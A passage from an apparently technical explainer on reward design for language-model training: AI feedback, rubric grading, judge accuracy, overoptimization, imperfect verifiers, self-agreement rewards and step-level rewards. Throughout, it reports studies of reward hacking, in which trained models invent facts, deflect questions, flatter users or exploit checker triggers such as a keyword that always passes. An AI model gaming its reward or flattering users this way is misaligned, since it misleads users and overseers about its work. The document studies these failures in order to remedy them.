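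In the first stage, a model trained only to be helpful answers prompts designed to provoke harmful responses. It is then prompted several times to criticize its answer using a randomly chosen principle and rewrite it. Supervised fine-tuning then trains a pretrained model on the rewritten answers.

In the second stage, the fine-tuned model writes two responses to each harmful prompt. A feedback model receives both as a multiple-choice question, along with a principle for choosing between them. One principle is to choose the response that "a wise, ethical, polite and friendly person would more likely ...". The feedback model's probabilities for "(A)" and "(B)" become the label, for example 0.8 and 0.2. These graded labels worked much better than labels that recorded only the preferred response. When the feedback model reasoned before answering, its probabilities were usually close to 0 or 1.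 The researchers then had to limit them to between 0.4 and 0.6, because otherwise the trained model's responses became too extreme.

The resulting reward model was trained on 182,831 AI comparisons about harmlessness and 135,296 human comparisons about helpfulness, so people still supplied more than two-fifths of the data. Crowdworkers judged the final model less harmful, at a given level of helpfulness, than models trained on human feedback alone. But the test somewhat favored the new method, because the crowdworkers were told to prefer explanations over evasive answers, while the older human data probably favored evasive answers.

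Lee, Phatale and colleagues (2023) at Google ran a cleaner comparison in *RLAIF vs. RLHF*, keeping the training pipeline the same and changing only who labeled the pairs. Human evaluators preferred the AI-feedback model's summaries to those of a supervised baseline 71% of the time, against 73% for the human-feedback model. For helpful dialogue the figures were 63% and 64%. Neither difference was statistically significant, and the two models were about even when compared directly. The AI-feedback model gave harmless responses 88% of the time, against 76% for the human-feedback model and 64% for the baseline. AI labels cost less than a tenth as much as human labels. However, the order of the two responses influenced the AI labeler's choice, especially with small models, so Lee and colleagues asked about each pair in both orders and averaged the results.

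They also tried training without a reward model. The judge rated each response from 1 to 10, and the reward was its average rating, weighted by the probability it gave each number. Evaluators preferred the resulting summaries 60% of the time over those produced using a reward model trained on the same judge's labels. One likely reason is that a reward model becomes outdated, as in Pong, because it learns from the early policy's responses and then scores those of a policy that has changed.

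### Grading against a rubric

Asking a judge for a score out of ten doesn't specify what it should look for. A rubric lists the criteria, which a judge model checks one by one. Lambert recounts that AI feedback began with pairwise labels and later expanded to include rubrics. Rubrics let developers use reinforcement learning on open-ended questions that no program can grade.

Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Rubrics as Rewards*, had a strong model write 7 to 20 criteria for each medical or scientific question, based on a reference answer. Each criterion is essential (weight 1.0), important (0.7), optional (0.3) or a pitfall to avoid (0.9). The reward is the weight of the criteria that the response meets divided by the total weight:

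r = Σ wⱼ · cⱼ / Σ wⱼ

where cⱼ is 1 if the response meets criterion j and 0 if it does not. Suppose that a user reports sudden chest pain, and two responses get these verdicts:

| Criterion | Weight | Response A | Response B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tells the user to call emergency services | 1.0 | Yes | No |
| Mentions a possible heart attack | 0.7 | Yes | Yes |
| Lists other symptoms to watch for | 0.7 | No | Yes |
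| Uses plain language | 0.3 | No | Yes |
| Avoids false reassurance | 0.9 | Yes | Yes |
| **Reward** | **3.6 in total** | **2.6 / 3.6 = 0.72** | **2.6 / 3.6 = 0.72** |

Response B never tells the user to call an ambulance, yet it earns the same reward as response A. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) calls this problem compensation, because meeting easy criteria makes up for missing a critical one. It also describes alternatives, such as grouping criteria so that a response gets credit only if it meets all of them. Another is to give the judge the whole rubric and ask for a single mark. A single mark worked best for Gunjal and colleagues, who found fixed weights brittle, but it makes the reward harder to trace. Replacing each yes or no with the judge's probability of a yes changes little, according to *How Reward Gain Imbalance Shapes Ranking* (2026), because most of these probabilities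 are already close to 0 or 1.

Gunjal and colleagues tested the resulting models on HealthBench, a set of medical conversations with criteria written by physicians. Models trained with a plain mark out of ten scored 23.9%. Letting the judge see a reference answer raised this to 31.7%, and rubrics based on reference answers raised it to 35.9%. Rubrics written by physicians did about as well, at 34.8%. Most of the gain came from the reference answer and a smaller part from the rubric. GPT-4o-mini was both the judge in training and the grader in the main evaluation, so some of the improvement may have been specific to that judge. The smaller gain on multiple-choice science questions is harder to explain this way.

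Commercial developers combine several signals. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) lists correctness, helpfulness, safety, whether users like the response, and whether it follows the Model Spec, the company's description of how its models should behave.

### How often are model judges right?

When the criteria are concrete, a good model judge agrees with people about as often as people agree with one another. In *SLR-Eval* (2026), which covers software specifications, two reviewers agreed on 89.6% of 852 verdicts, and a model judging each item once agreed with a reviewer on 89.9%. *Step-wise Rubric Rewards for LLM Reasoning* (2026) reports 89.3% agreement for a much smaller judge, on responses from an actual training run.

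Cheap judges can be far worse than leading models. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues, 2026) compared several with a panel of three leading models. On medical criteria, GPT-OSS-120B agreed with the panel's majority 92% of the time, GPT-4o-mini 83% and Qwen3-30B-A3B 62%. Nearly all of Qwen3-30B-A3B's errors gave responses too much credit, and a policy can exploit errors of this kind.

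Matters of taste are also harder for model judges. In *The Geometry of LLM-as-Judge* (2026), agreement between models and people reached 88% of the level of agreement among people when the rubric asked about the quality of the work, but only 58% and 66% on two subjective rubrics. Agreement among model judges is a poor substitute for checking them against people. In *Agreement Without Alignment* (2026), clarifying the wording of rubrics made model judges agree more with one another but no more with people.

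### Length and flattery

Raters also have preferences that developers would rather not reward. Lambert lists long answers, certain kinds of formatting, and a good opening, which can decide a comparison by itself. In experiments by Lee and colleagues, training on either human or AI feedback made responses longer, but both trained models still beat the baseline after a correction for length.

Sycophancy, which means agreeing with or flattering the user at the expense of truth, is harder to remove. In *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026) show how a mild preference among raters can become a strong habit in the model. Suppose a user states a false belief, and the starting model agrees 20% of the time. If raters prefer agreement to correction in 60% of comparisons, the Bradley-Terry gap is log(0.6/0.4) ≈ 0.41. With a KL coefficient of 0.1, the previous section's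 formula for the optimal policy multiplies the odds of agreeing by exp(0.41/0.1), or about 58, so the trained model agrees 94% of the time.

The same arithmetic works in the other direction when raters prefer the correction. To find out which case is more common, Shapira and colleagues took questions in which the user suggests a wrong answer, generated 64 agreeing and 64 correcting responses to each, and scored them with public reward models. The correcting responses had the higher average score on most prompts, but the agreeing responses did on roughly 30% to 40%. When a reward model then picked the best of several samples, increasing the number of samples raised sycophancy on the prompts where agreement scored higher and lowered it on the others.

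It is less certain why raters would favor agreement. They may find it kinder, or they may share the user's mistake. If shared mistakes contribute, the bias should be strongest when the same person writes the prompt and judges the responses. Shapira and colleagues conjecture this but have not tested it.

In April 2025, OpenAI began rolling back an update to GPT-4o three days after finishing its release because the model had become sycophantic. It flattered users, validated their doubts and encouraged impulsive decisions. The update had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that this and other changes weakened the main reward signal, which had limited sycophancy. Some expert testers had felt that the model was slightly off, but OpenAI released it because users in a small trial liked it. The trial was unlikely to catch the problem because it also measured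 what users liked.

### When the score rises and quality falls

A reward model can look accurate and still fail once a policy trains against it. *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) gives an example with three possible answers. Two have a probability of 49% each, and the reward model ranks them correctly. The third has a probability of only 2%, and it is the worst answer but gets the highest reward. Reward and quality are correlated on samples from the starting model, so an ordinary accuracy test shows few errors. Training then moves probability onto the third answer.

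Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, were the first to measure this effect carefully. Human labels would have cost too much, so they treated the judgments of a "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters as the truth. They used it to label 100,000 pairs, then trained smaller "proxy" reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on these labels. Finally, they trained a policy against a proxy and tracked its scores from both the proxy and the gold model.

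The proxy score kept rising. The gold score rose at first, then peaked and fell. With d as the square root of the KL divergence from the starting policy, the gold score under reinforcement learning followed

R(d) = d · (a − b · log d)

where a and b are constants fitted to the data. The curve peaks at d = exp(a/b − 1). With made-up values of a = 1 and b = 0.4, the peak is at d ≈ 4.5, and by d ≈ 12.2 the policy is no better than when it started. With b = 0.3 the peak moves out to about 10.3. Larger reward models had a smaller b, so policies could train against them for longer and reach a higher peak. More comparisons helped too, but with fewer than about 2,000 the reward models did little better than chance, whatever their size. A larger policy did not overoptimize more than a small one. The KL penalty had the same effect as stopping early: it limited the drift, but at any given distance from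 the starting model the gold score was no better. Gao and colleagues warn that this last result may depend on their settings.

The "truth" in this experiment was a model that labeled every pair without noise, whereas real raters contradict one another and share biases that more data doesn't remove. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) also notes that Gao and colleagues found no explicit law for the effect of preference dataset size. Still, the basic pattern has held up. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024), using GPT-4's judgments as a stand-in for true quality, found that the same formula fits DPO and related methods, which have no separate reward model, and that correcting for length did not eliminate overoptimization.

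*Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* (2026) describes a reward model that had accidentally learned to give high scores to apologies. In *Rent-Seeking Language Models*, Wang, Du and colleagues (2026) found that 41% to 66% of the gain in the proxy score did not appear in a gold score. They trained policies against two reward models of equal accuracy, neither of which verified facts. Policies trained against the one that rewarded confident detail invented facts about nonexistent things in at least 97% of tests. Those trained against the other, which rewarded displays of diligence, deflected 67% to 98% of factual questions.

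Rubrics do not prevent this. Mahmoud and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter model with either GPT-4o-mini or the more accurate GPT-OSS-120B as the judge, and the panel regraded the responses every 25 steps. When the weaker judge newly credited a criterion on medical questions, all three panel members rejected the credit 39% of the time at the start and 65% by the end. With the stronger judge, the share stayed between 15% and 21%. Both judges made the same kinds of mistake in similar proportions, such as crediting a response that met only half of a two-part criterion or treating something implied as stated.

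A second problem was that even the panel's preference reversed when it graded without the rubric. With the rubric, the panel preferred the model trained with the stronger judge to the original on 85.8% of medical prompts. Without it, the same three models preferred the original on 78.4%. On a seven-point scale, the trained model's answers had gained 1.07 points for completeness but lost 0.85 for factual correctness and 2.91 for conciseness. The rubrics gave 90.2% of their weight to things an answer should contain and only 8.6% to errors and other things it should avoid, which may explain why the trained model's answers grew longer and made more false claims. Rubric writers can easily list the facts that belong in an answer, but listing every possible error is nearly impossible. Mahmoud and colleagues did not test this explanation directly and had only one training run per setting.

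### Remedies

One group of remedies uses a KL penalty or early stopping to limit how far the policy can exploit the reward. Early stopping requires a sign that quality has peaked, which the reward doesn't provide. Mahmoud and colleagues propose a test that needs no outside judge. They put the rubric in the policy's prompt, sample ten answers, and measure how likely the policy would be to write the same answers without the rubric. When this likelihood stopped catching up with the likelihood given the rubric, real improvement had usually stopped too, and the best point by this test was within 100 training steps of the panel's. The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) argues that developers need both limits on optimization and better rewards, because limits don't repair an unreliable reward and a better reward can still fail under enough optimization.

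Other remedies improve the reward. *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Regret Optimization for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) lists several, including ensembles of reward models and repeated rounds of preference collection. An ensemble helps because a response that exploits an error in one model may not score well on the others. Fresh comparisons address the problem that Christiano and colleagues saw in Pong, though they require more labeling. Shapira and colleagues calculate the smallest penalty on agreement that stops sycophancy from increasing. In the example above, the penalty is 0.41, which cancels the raters' bias and returns the model to agreeing 20% of the time. However, applying the penalty requires a reliable detector of agreement with false beliefs, and the policy may learn to exploit the detector's errors too.

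A less resource-intensive approach is to make the reward less predictable. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) removes a random part of each rubric at every training step. It scores all responses to a prompt on the same remaining criteria so that their rewards stay comparable. Removing 30% to 50% of the criteria worked best. Wang and colleagues tested occasional audits with a penalty for bad responses. For the same expected penalty, frequent audits with mild penalties worked better than rare audits with severe ones, and random audits were as efficient as targeted ones.

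A more accurate judge helps a great deal but costs more to run. In experiments by Mahmoud and colleagues, a stronger judge reduced the loss of overall quality from 2.26 points to 0.95 on medical questions and from 1.65 to 0.31 on scientific ones. Even in the better of these two runs, judges without the rubric preferred the trained model's answer to the original model's on only 37.6% of prompts.

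## When can a program supply the reward?

A program can supply the reward when checking a response is much easier than producing one. *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?* (He, Zuo and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of integration, where finding a formula for an integral can be very hard, but a program can test a proposed formula by evaluating it at a few points. Kyars, in *What is RLVR?*, lists mathematics, code, proofs, tools and agent environments as the domains of RLVR.

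### What a verifier takes in and returns

A verifier takes in a response and something to check it against. It usually returns 1 for a pass and 0 for a fail.

For a math problem, the grading program receives the response and the answer key. It extracts the final answer, often from a box that the prompt asks for, and puts it into a standard form. It then compares it with the key as text, as numbers within a tolerance, or by algebra. For code, the grading program runs the submitted code on a set of inputs and compares the outputs with the expected ones.

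A formal proof is written in a language such as Lean, in which every inference follows explicit rules. The verifier receives the statement and the proposed proof. Unlike an answer checker, which ignores the working, it checks every inference, and a single invalid one means a reward of 0. It still doesn't check the informal reasoning that the model wrote while looking for the proof.

For an agent task, the verifier can check the final state of the environment instead of the agent's text. Suppose a user asks an agent to move a flight booking to Friday. The program compares the final database with the expected one. The booking should show Friday, the fee should appear once, and nobody else's booking should have changed. For a task on a computer, the program might check that a file exists in the right folder with the right contents. The agent can reach the expected state through any sequence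 of actions, including a wasteful one.

### DeepSeek-R1's two rules

*DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes a very simple reward. It applied to R1-Zero, a version of the model that went straight from pretraining to reinforcement learning:

reward = accuracy reward + format reward

The reward had two equally weighted parts. The accuracy reward came from checking a boxed answer or running code against test cases. The format reward required the model to put its reasoning between one pair of tags. The researchers set no rules for what the reasoning should contain, because they wanted to see how it would develop without their influence. On AIME 2024, an American mathematics competition for high-school students, accuracy rose from 15.6% to 77.9% during training, and the reasoning grew much longer.

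The researchers did not use a learned reward model to score either whole answers or individual steps in reasoning tasks. They had found that such models are prone to reward hacking in large training runs. Retraining the reward model to keep up with the policy would also have taken a lot of compute and complicated training. A fixed rule avoids both problems, but it can be wrong from the start.

### How checks fail

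*Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026) reviews 58 studies of verifier errors. Programs that compare a model's answer with an answer key mostly err by rejecting correct answers. If the key has 1/2 and the model writes 0.5, a plain text comparison marks the answer wrong. In mathematics, at least 99% of the answers these programs accept are correct, but the programs accept only 86% to 93% of correct answers on average. On general science questions, they accept 35% to 58% of correct answers. In one audit of 226,000 rejected responses, 38.5% were correct, and most of these differed from the key only in language, formatting or notation.

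Small changes to a checker's settings can greatly affect which answers it accepts. In one audit, four configurations of widely used checkers accepted between 53.8% and 95.2% of the same rewritten correct answers. The audit also found that one checker accepted answers that were off by one whenever the correct answer was 10,000 or more.

Code tests tend to err in the other direction, by accepting wrong programs. If the task is to return the largest number in a list, and every list in the tests is in ascending order, a program that returns the last number passes. Gupta and Joshi report that the original tests of MBPP, a collection of short Python tasks, accepted 15.3% of a base model's samples that a fuller set of tests rejected. On inspection, only about half of these samples were wrong, so the fuller tests had errors too. Tests that models write can be too strict, and in one study of software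 repairs, 61.9% of such tests were defective and rejected the reference solution.

A proof checker can reliably verify that a proof proves its formal statement, but someone first has to translate the problem into that statement. If a translation error makes the statement trivial, a trivial proof earns the full reward. An audit of five Lean benchmarks produced 4,833 findings, including trivial statements and statements that nobody could prove.

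Finally, a right answer can follow from wrong reasoning, as when two errors canceled out in the pencil problem. On a multiple-choice question with four options, a blind guess is right a quarter of the time, and the reward then also goes to whatever reasoning came before it. Gupta and Joshi point out that this is an error only if the designer wants to reward valid reasoning and not just a correct answer. In that case, the verifier accepted a bad response, and better matching of answers would not have helped.

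### An imperfect checker with numbers

Suppose a checker accepts 20% of incorrect responses and rejects 10% of correct ones, and the model answers correctly a quarter of the time. Of 1,000 responses, 250 are correct, and the checker accepts 225 of them. It also accepts 150 of the 750 incorrect ones, so 40% of the 375 rewarded responses are incorrect.

Training on these rewards still helps. The average reward is 0.375 and the standard deviation is 0.484, so GRPO gives an accepted response an advantage of +1.29 and a rejected one −0.77. A correct response has a 90% chance of acceptance, so its average advantage is 0.9 × 1.29 − 0.1 × 0.77 ≈ +1.08. An incorrect response has a 20% chance, so its average advantage is 0.2 × 1.29 − 0.8 × 0.77 ≈ −0.36. With a perfect checker, the advantages would be +1.73 and −0.58. The checker's errors therefore shrink the gap between correct and incorrect responses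 from 2.31 to 1.45, a little over a third, but don't reverse it.

Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, show that the gap is always J/σ, where σ is the standard deviation of the rewards and

J = share of correct responses accepted − share of incorrect responses accepted

Here J = 0.9 − 0.2 = 0.7, and 0.7/0.484 = 1.45. In the simplest case, with one kind of correct response and one kind of incorrect response, the probability p of an incorrect response changes at the rate

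dp/dt = −η · (J/σ) · p² · (1 − p)²

where η is the learning rate. Every factor except J is positive, so the sign of J determines the direction. Training improves the model if J > 0, which means that the checker accepts correct responses more often than incorrect ones. If J = 0, the model drifts, and if J < 0, it gets worse.

Rad and colleagues tested this by training a 3-billion-parameter model on 10,239 Python problems and randomly flipping the pass/fail results of the unit tests. They ran each setting five times, without a KL penalty. Before this training, the model solved about 12.8% of the validation problems on its first attempt.

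| Incorrect responses accepted | Correct responses rejected | J | Solved after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0% | 1.0 | 20.8% |
| 20% | 10% | 0.7 | 18.6% |
| 0% | 70% | 0.3 | 16.0% |
| 70% | 0% | 0.3 | 14.6% |
| 50% | 50% | 0 | 13.4% |
| 60% | 50% | −0.1 | 0.16% |

The theory predicts that as long as J is positive, the checker's errors only slow training, and the model eventually becomes as good as one trained with a perfect checker. The experiment stopped after two passes through the data, which was too short to confirm this. Adding a KL penalty, which pulls the policy toward the reference model, changes the prediction. The policy then settles where the penalty balances the reward, and a smaller J leaves it making more mistakes permanently.

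In the two rows with J = 0.3, accepting bad code did more damage than rejecting good code, but this may not hold generally. *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) varied both error rates and found that the best unit-test score stayed between 0.878 and 0.906 whenever one rate was 5%, even if the other was 50%. These were mostly single runs, and the paper concludes that they do not show that either kind of error is generally preferable.

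### Errors that the model can learn to cause

The condition J > 0 assumes that the checker's errors are random, so that nothing in a response makes a false pass more likely. In *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) tested checkers that made consistent errors on arithmetic tasks. Consistently rejecting some correct answers had much the same effect as random errors. Consistently accepting some wrong answers could stop the model from improving or make its performance collapse, and the overall error rate did not predict which.

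Gupta and Joshi found that a model trained with a clean checker reached 85.6% accuracy. When the checker wrongly accepted responses containing the word "python", accuracy fell to 0.6%. When it wrongly accepted responses that opened with "Certainly", accuracy stalled at 64.3%. The model did not exploit a trigger that worked only half the time.

A checker with a high J at the start of training can still be exploited, because J depends on what the policy currently writes. If one response in 1,000 contains the trigger, the checker looks almost perfect. But responses with the trigger always pass, while others pass only when they are correct, so training makes the trigger more common. Once nearly every wrong response contains it, the checker accepts nearly every response and J is close to 0.

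Errors in real tests can be less dangerous. Gupta and Joshi report in *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (2026) that flawed MBPP tests raised the training reward by 8.37 points but hardly changed accuracy on new problems, and that false passes did not increase over 800 training steps. The model apparently found no single trick that worked across tasks.

### Agreement and confidence as rewards

If there is no answer key, the model's own answers can stand in for one. *TTRL* (Zuo, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) sampled 64 responses to each problem and treated the most common answer as correct. Responses with that answer got a reward of 1, and the others got 0. Training used 32 of the 64 responses.

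"TTRL: Test-Time Reinforcement Learning" trains a model directly on the test problems without the correct answers, rewarding responses that match the model's own majority vote. Qwen2.5-Math-7B went from 12.9% to 40.2% on AIME 2024, and its average over four benchmarks rose from 31.1% to 54.9%, although its score on the science benchmark GPQA fell slightly. The trained model can be more accurate than the starting model's majority vote, because the votes improve along with the model.

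The Qwen figures need some caution because Qwen2.5-Math-7B had probably seen many of the problems in MATH-500, one of the four benchmarks, during pretraining. Gupta and Joshi cite a study in which the model, given the first 60% of each problem, could reproduce the rest for 54.6% of them. Even random rewards raise the model's score on MATH-500. But the method also raised Llama 3.1 8B's average from 26.8% to 35.0%, and that model could reproduce the rest of only 3.8% of the problems.

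Early in training, only 37% of the majority answers were correct, but 92% of the rewards were. This is possible because wrong answers usually differ from one another. Suppose eight responses to a problem give the wrong answer 28 twice, the correct answer 18 once, and five other wrong answers once each. The majority answer, 28, is wrong, but the five other wrong answers correctly get a reward of 0, so five of the eight rewards are right.

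The 92% is less reassuring than it looks because the checker in this example accepts no correct responses and two of the seven wrong ones, so J = 0 − 2/7 ≈ −0.29. Whenever the majority is wrong, the correct answer gets no reward and J cannot be positive for that problem. *On the Reliability of Majority-Vote Pseudo-Labels in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) found that training could even make a model fail problems that the majority had first answered correctly, and attributes this to repeatedly rewarding wrong majority answers. Average scores can hide such losses. In one study that Gupta and Joshi describe, three models together lost 21.6% of problems and newly learned only 0.7%, while their average accuracy stayed flat or rose.

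Other methods reward confidence. One uses the probability of the whole response, and another the average log-probability of its tokens. A third, called self-certainty, measures how far the model's next-token probabilities are from uniform. None of them measures whether the answer is right, and a model can exploit each in a different way. Take the three-token response from the first section, with probabilities of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.5. Its total probability is 0.36 and its average log-probability is −0.34. Adding a predictable token with a probability of 0.99 lowers the total slightly, to 0.356, but raises the average to −0.26. Rewarding total probability therefore favors short responses, and He and colleagues found that models trained this way wrote answers that were too brief. Rewarding the average favors padding, and their models trained on it repeated themselves.

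### When self-agreement collapses

He and colleagues explain why all these rewards eventually stop helping. With a majority-vote reward, the optimal policy multiplies the odds of the majority answer by exp(1/β). Suppose that answer starts at 40% and β = 1. If every round of training reached the optimum, its probability would rise to 64%, then 83%, then 93%. Actual updates are smaller but move in the same direction. The model becomes more certain of the answer it already preferred, which helps only if that answer was right. When He and colleagues used a confidence reward to train a model on 25 problems, one at a time, its top answer changed between right and wrong on only three of them.

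On a set of about 17,000 problems, training with majority-vote rewards at first matched training with real answers. Then accuracy fell while the majority-vote reward kept rising. Tuning delayed this collapse, but even the most stable settings collapsed after about 1,000 steps. Training on 32 or 128 problems was stable over 600 steps, while training on 512 or more led to collapse. This helps explain why the method does well when it trains on a small benchmark.

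Training on 32 problems improved scores on other benchmarks even when nearly all the majority answers used to assign rewards were wrong. The model can't have learned correct solutions from those rewards. He and colleagues suggest that the training makes the model more decisive on other problems too, which helps where its preferred answer is correct.

*Collective Dynamics of Self-Reinforcement* (Ding, 2026) offers a theory of why more problems make collapse more likely. The problems share the model's parameters, so training on any of them can strengthen a general bias toward some answer. With N problems, each gets 1/N of the training signal, and the model takes about N times as long to settle on an answer to each one individually. The shared bias grows at a rate that doesn't depend on N, so it has more time to take over when there are more problems. In the extreme, the model gives the same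 answer to every problem. The critical number of problems, above which collapse occurs, is roughly proportional to 1/λ², where λ is how strongly the shared bias affects each problem.

In a small Transformer, the type of network behind most language models, removing the shared direction prevented collapse, and restoring it brought collapse back. This supports the mechanism, but the theory can't yet predict whether an individual run will collapse. Its predictions were right no more often than a guess of collapse every time.

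A little outside information helps. Gupta and Joshi describe a method that uses Lean to check the majority answer before rewarding it. One model averaged 35.40 across nine benchmarks with this method and 35.56 with correct answers. In another study, supplying correct answers for 20% of the problems prevented collapse if the researchers chose the problems carefully, but not if they chose them at random.

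### Tasks that resist checking, and mixed rewards

Open-ended tasks such as writing stories and giving medical advice remain hard for a program to check. An experiment has a clear result, but getting it may take days.

When a task has a reference answer but no reliable way to compare a response with it, the reward can be the probability that the model gives the reference answer after writing its reasoning. Gupta and Joshi report that one version, RLPR, ranked correct responses above incorrect ones about 90% of the time on general questions, compared with 61% for a rule-based checker. The method still gives too little credit to correct paraphrases of the reference answer.

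Another option is to use a model only where the rule is weak. TinyV uses a 1.5-billion-parameter model to recheck answers that the rule rejects. This added 2.6 to 2.8 points of accuracy and made each training step 6% longer. Using a model to check every answer can be worse than using a rule. On MATH-500, one rule-based checker accepted no wrong answers and rejected 10.4% of correct ones, so its J (one minus the two error rates) was about 0.90. A language model on the same task accepted 33.6% of wrong answers and rejected 16.2% of correct ones, for a J of about 0.50.

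Developers can also choose the reward by the type of prompt. The last training stage of *DeepSeek-R1* kept R1-Zero's rules for mathematics, code and logic, and used reward models for general requests. The helpfulness model was trained on 66,000 pairs and scored only the final summary, to interfere less with the reasoning. The safety model was trained on 106,000 labeled examples and scored the whole response, including the reasoning. A third reward measured the share of words in the chain of thought that were in the right language. It slightly reduced performance, but the team kept it because it made the reasoning easier to read. Rewards based on preferences were used only in the final 400 of that stage's 1,700 steps, because using them for longer could lead to reward hacking.

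A newer method deals with checks that take too much computation to run every time. In *Language Models Learn to Improve Language Models* (2026), Lin, Wang and colleagues at Amazon and four universities trained a model to propose changes to how other language models are trained. The true reward is how much a proposal lowers the other model's prediction error, but measuring this requires a training run. For a model with 486 million parameters, one run takes about 45 GPU-hours. A typical reinforcement learning setup would need 25,600 such runs, costing over $16 million.

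The researchers therefore combined three kinds of feedback. A fixed language model read records of real experiments and predicted how much each proposal would help. Separate rules gave low rewards to proposals that were impossible to implement or that repeated earlier ones. Periodically, the researchers ran some of the proposals with the highest predicted gains and added the results to the records. Without these updates, the predictor eventually ranked proposals worse than chance, because the policy had begun to produce ideas that the old records didn't cover.

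On new tasks with ordinary language models, the trained 27-billion-parameter model's proposals lowered the error by 0.017 bits per byte on average, compared with 0.0065 for GPT-6-sol, a leading general model. However, 39% of its proposals made the language model worse, compared with 30% for GPT-6-sol when it could read 300 past experiments. Anyone using the trained model's proposals would still have to run the experiments to find out which ones worked.

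## Is it better to reward the steps or the answer?

An outcome reward reinforces every step that led to a correct answer, while a process reward scores each step. In mathematics, where most of the evidence comes from, step scores can help if the training still depends mainly on checking the final answer. If step scores replace that check, models can learn to raise their scores without solving more problems.

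### What makes a step good?

A step can be good because it is valid, meaning that it is true and follows from what came before. It can also be good because it is useful, meaning that it raises the chance of a correct answer. The two usually go together, but not always. In the pencil problem, a model could write "24 pencils make two dozen", which is valid but gets it no closer to the answer. It could also write 6 × 24 = 134 and correct this a line later. If the model nearly always corrects such mistakes, the invalid step barely lowers its chance of a correct answer.

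Zhang, Zheng and colleagues (2025), in *The Lessons of Developing Process Reward Models in Mathematical Reasoning*, assign judgments of a step's validity and its usefulness to different kinds of model. A process reward model should judge whether the current step is correct, while a value model, like the one in PPO, predicts the chance of eventual success. In practice, the two judgments are not always kept separate. Uesato and colleagues told annotators to mark a step as a major mistake if it stated something incorrect, which tests validity, or if the solution could no longer succeed without undoing it, which tests usefulness.

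### Rewarding the change in the chance of success

To reward usefulness, developers can apply to whole steps the measure described earlier for tokens: the change in the chance of success. If V₀ is the chance of a correct answer before the model starts and Vₜ is the chance after step t, the reward for step t is

rₜ = Vₜ − Vₜ₋₁

Suppose a shop raises the price of an $80 coat by 25% and then cuts the new price by 20%. What does the coat cost now? A model that solves such problems half the time writes four steps, with these made-up chances of success:

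| Step | Chance of success afterward | Step reward | Credit from an outcome reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. 25% of 80 is 20, so the price rises to $100. | 0.7 | +0.2 | +0.5 |
| 2. Up 25% and down 20% is up 5% overall, so the coat costs $84. | 0.2 | −0.5 | +0.5 |
| 3. No, the 20% cut applies to $100, so it takes off $20. | 0.9 | +0.7 | +0.5 |
| 4. 100 − 20 = 80. The coat costs $80. | 1.0 | +0.1 | +0.5 |

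The outcome reward of 1 is 0.5 more than expected, so even the mistaken second step gets credit. Step rewards penalize that step and give most of the credit to the correction.

As with tokens, the step rewards always add up to the total gain, here 0.5, because the chances in the middle cancel out. A model can't raise its total by padding, because a step that leaves the chance unchanged earns nothing. It also can't gain by making mistakes and then fixing them. Steps 2 and 3 together earn +0.2, the same as a single step from 0.7 to 0.9. A reward of one point for every valid step would let the model gain from both padding and fixing its own mistakes.

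Step 3 is the most useful of the four steps, but it would fail along with step 2 under the labeling rule Uesato and colleagues used, because it comes after the first major mistake.

The chance of success also depends on which model finishes the solution. *Reward Models Are Secretly Value Functions* (Nikulkov, 2026) notes that such a score measures the expected outcome, not the quality of the text so far. If a stronger model recovered from step 2 almost every time, that step would barely lower the score, even though it would be just as wrong.

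### Where step labels come from

The most direct way to evaluate steps is to ask people. In *Let's Verify Step by Step* (Lightman, Kosaraju et al., 2023), labelers marked each step of a model's solution as positive, negative or neutral, with neutral covering steps that were subtly misleading, or valid but unhelpful. The resulting dataset, PRM800K, has 800,000 labels on 75,000 solutions to 12,000 problems from MATH, a collection of competition problems much harder than those in GSM8K. Labelers stopped at the first error, which kept the cost down but left any later corrections in the solution unlabeled.

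The OpenAI team mainly showed labelers wrong solutions that its current reward model had rated highly, because each contained at least one step the model had misjudged. In a simulation with a large reward model as the labeler, choosing solutions this way made the data about 2.6 times as efficient.

A cheaper method is repeated completion, which is associated with the Math-Shepherd dataset. Like VinePPO, it samples several continuations from a point in the solution and counts how many succeed, but it uses the counts as labels to train a step scorer. Zhang and colleagues used eight completions per step. If two of the eight succeed after step 2 of the coat problem, the step's chance of success is about 0.25. Developers can train on that fraction or convert it to a yes or no. Zhang and colleagues got the best results with the most lenient cutoff they tried, which counts a step as correct if any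 of the eight completions succeeds.

*Better Process Supervision with Bi-directional Rewarding Signals* (2025) points out that training on such labels is essentially training a value model. The labels can't distinguish a bad step from a hard problem. If a step counts as correct when at least one of eight completions succeeds, a wrong step that the model recovers from one time in ten has a 57% chance of being labeled correct. A valid step in a problem so hard that the model finishes it only one time in ten has the same chance, so 43% of such steps are labeled incorrect.

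Another option is to have a strong language model judge each step. Zhang and colleagues trained the same 7-billion-parameter model on labels from each source and tested it in two ways. In ProcessBench, a model must find the first wrong step in a solution or declare that there is none. The F1 score is the harmonic mean of its accuracy on flawed and flawless solutions, so a model that approves everything scores zero. In the other test, the model chose the best of eight answers and was scored on how often that answer was correct.

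| Source of the step labels | Training samples | F1 at finding errors | Correct when choosing one of eight answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repeated completion (Math-Shepherd) | 440,000 | 28.9 | 64.3% |
| Repeated completion (new data) | 860,000 | 40.1 | 65.9% |
| Model judge | 860,000 | 46.5 | 65.3% |
| People (PRM800K) | 264,000 | 56.5 | 64.9% |

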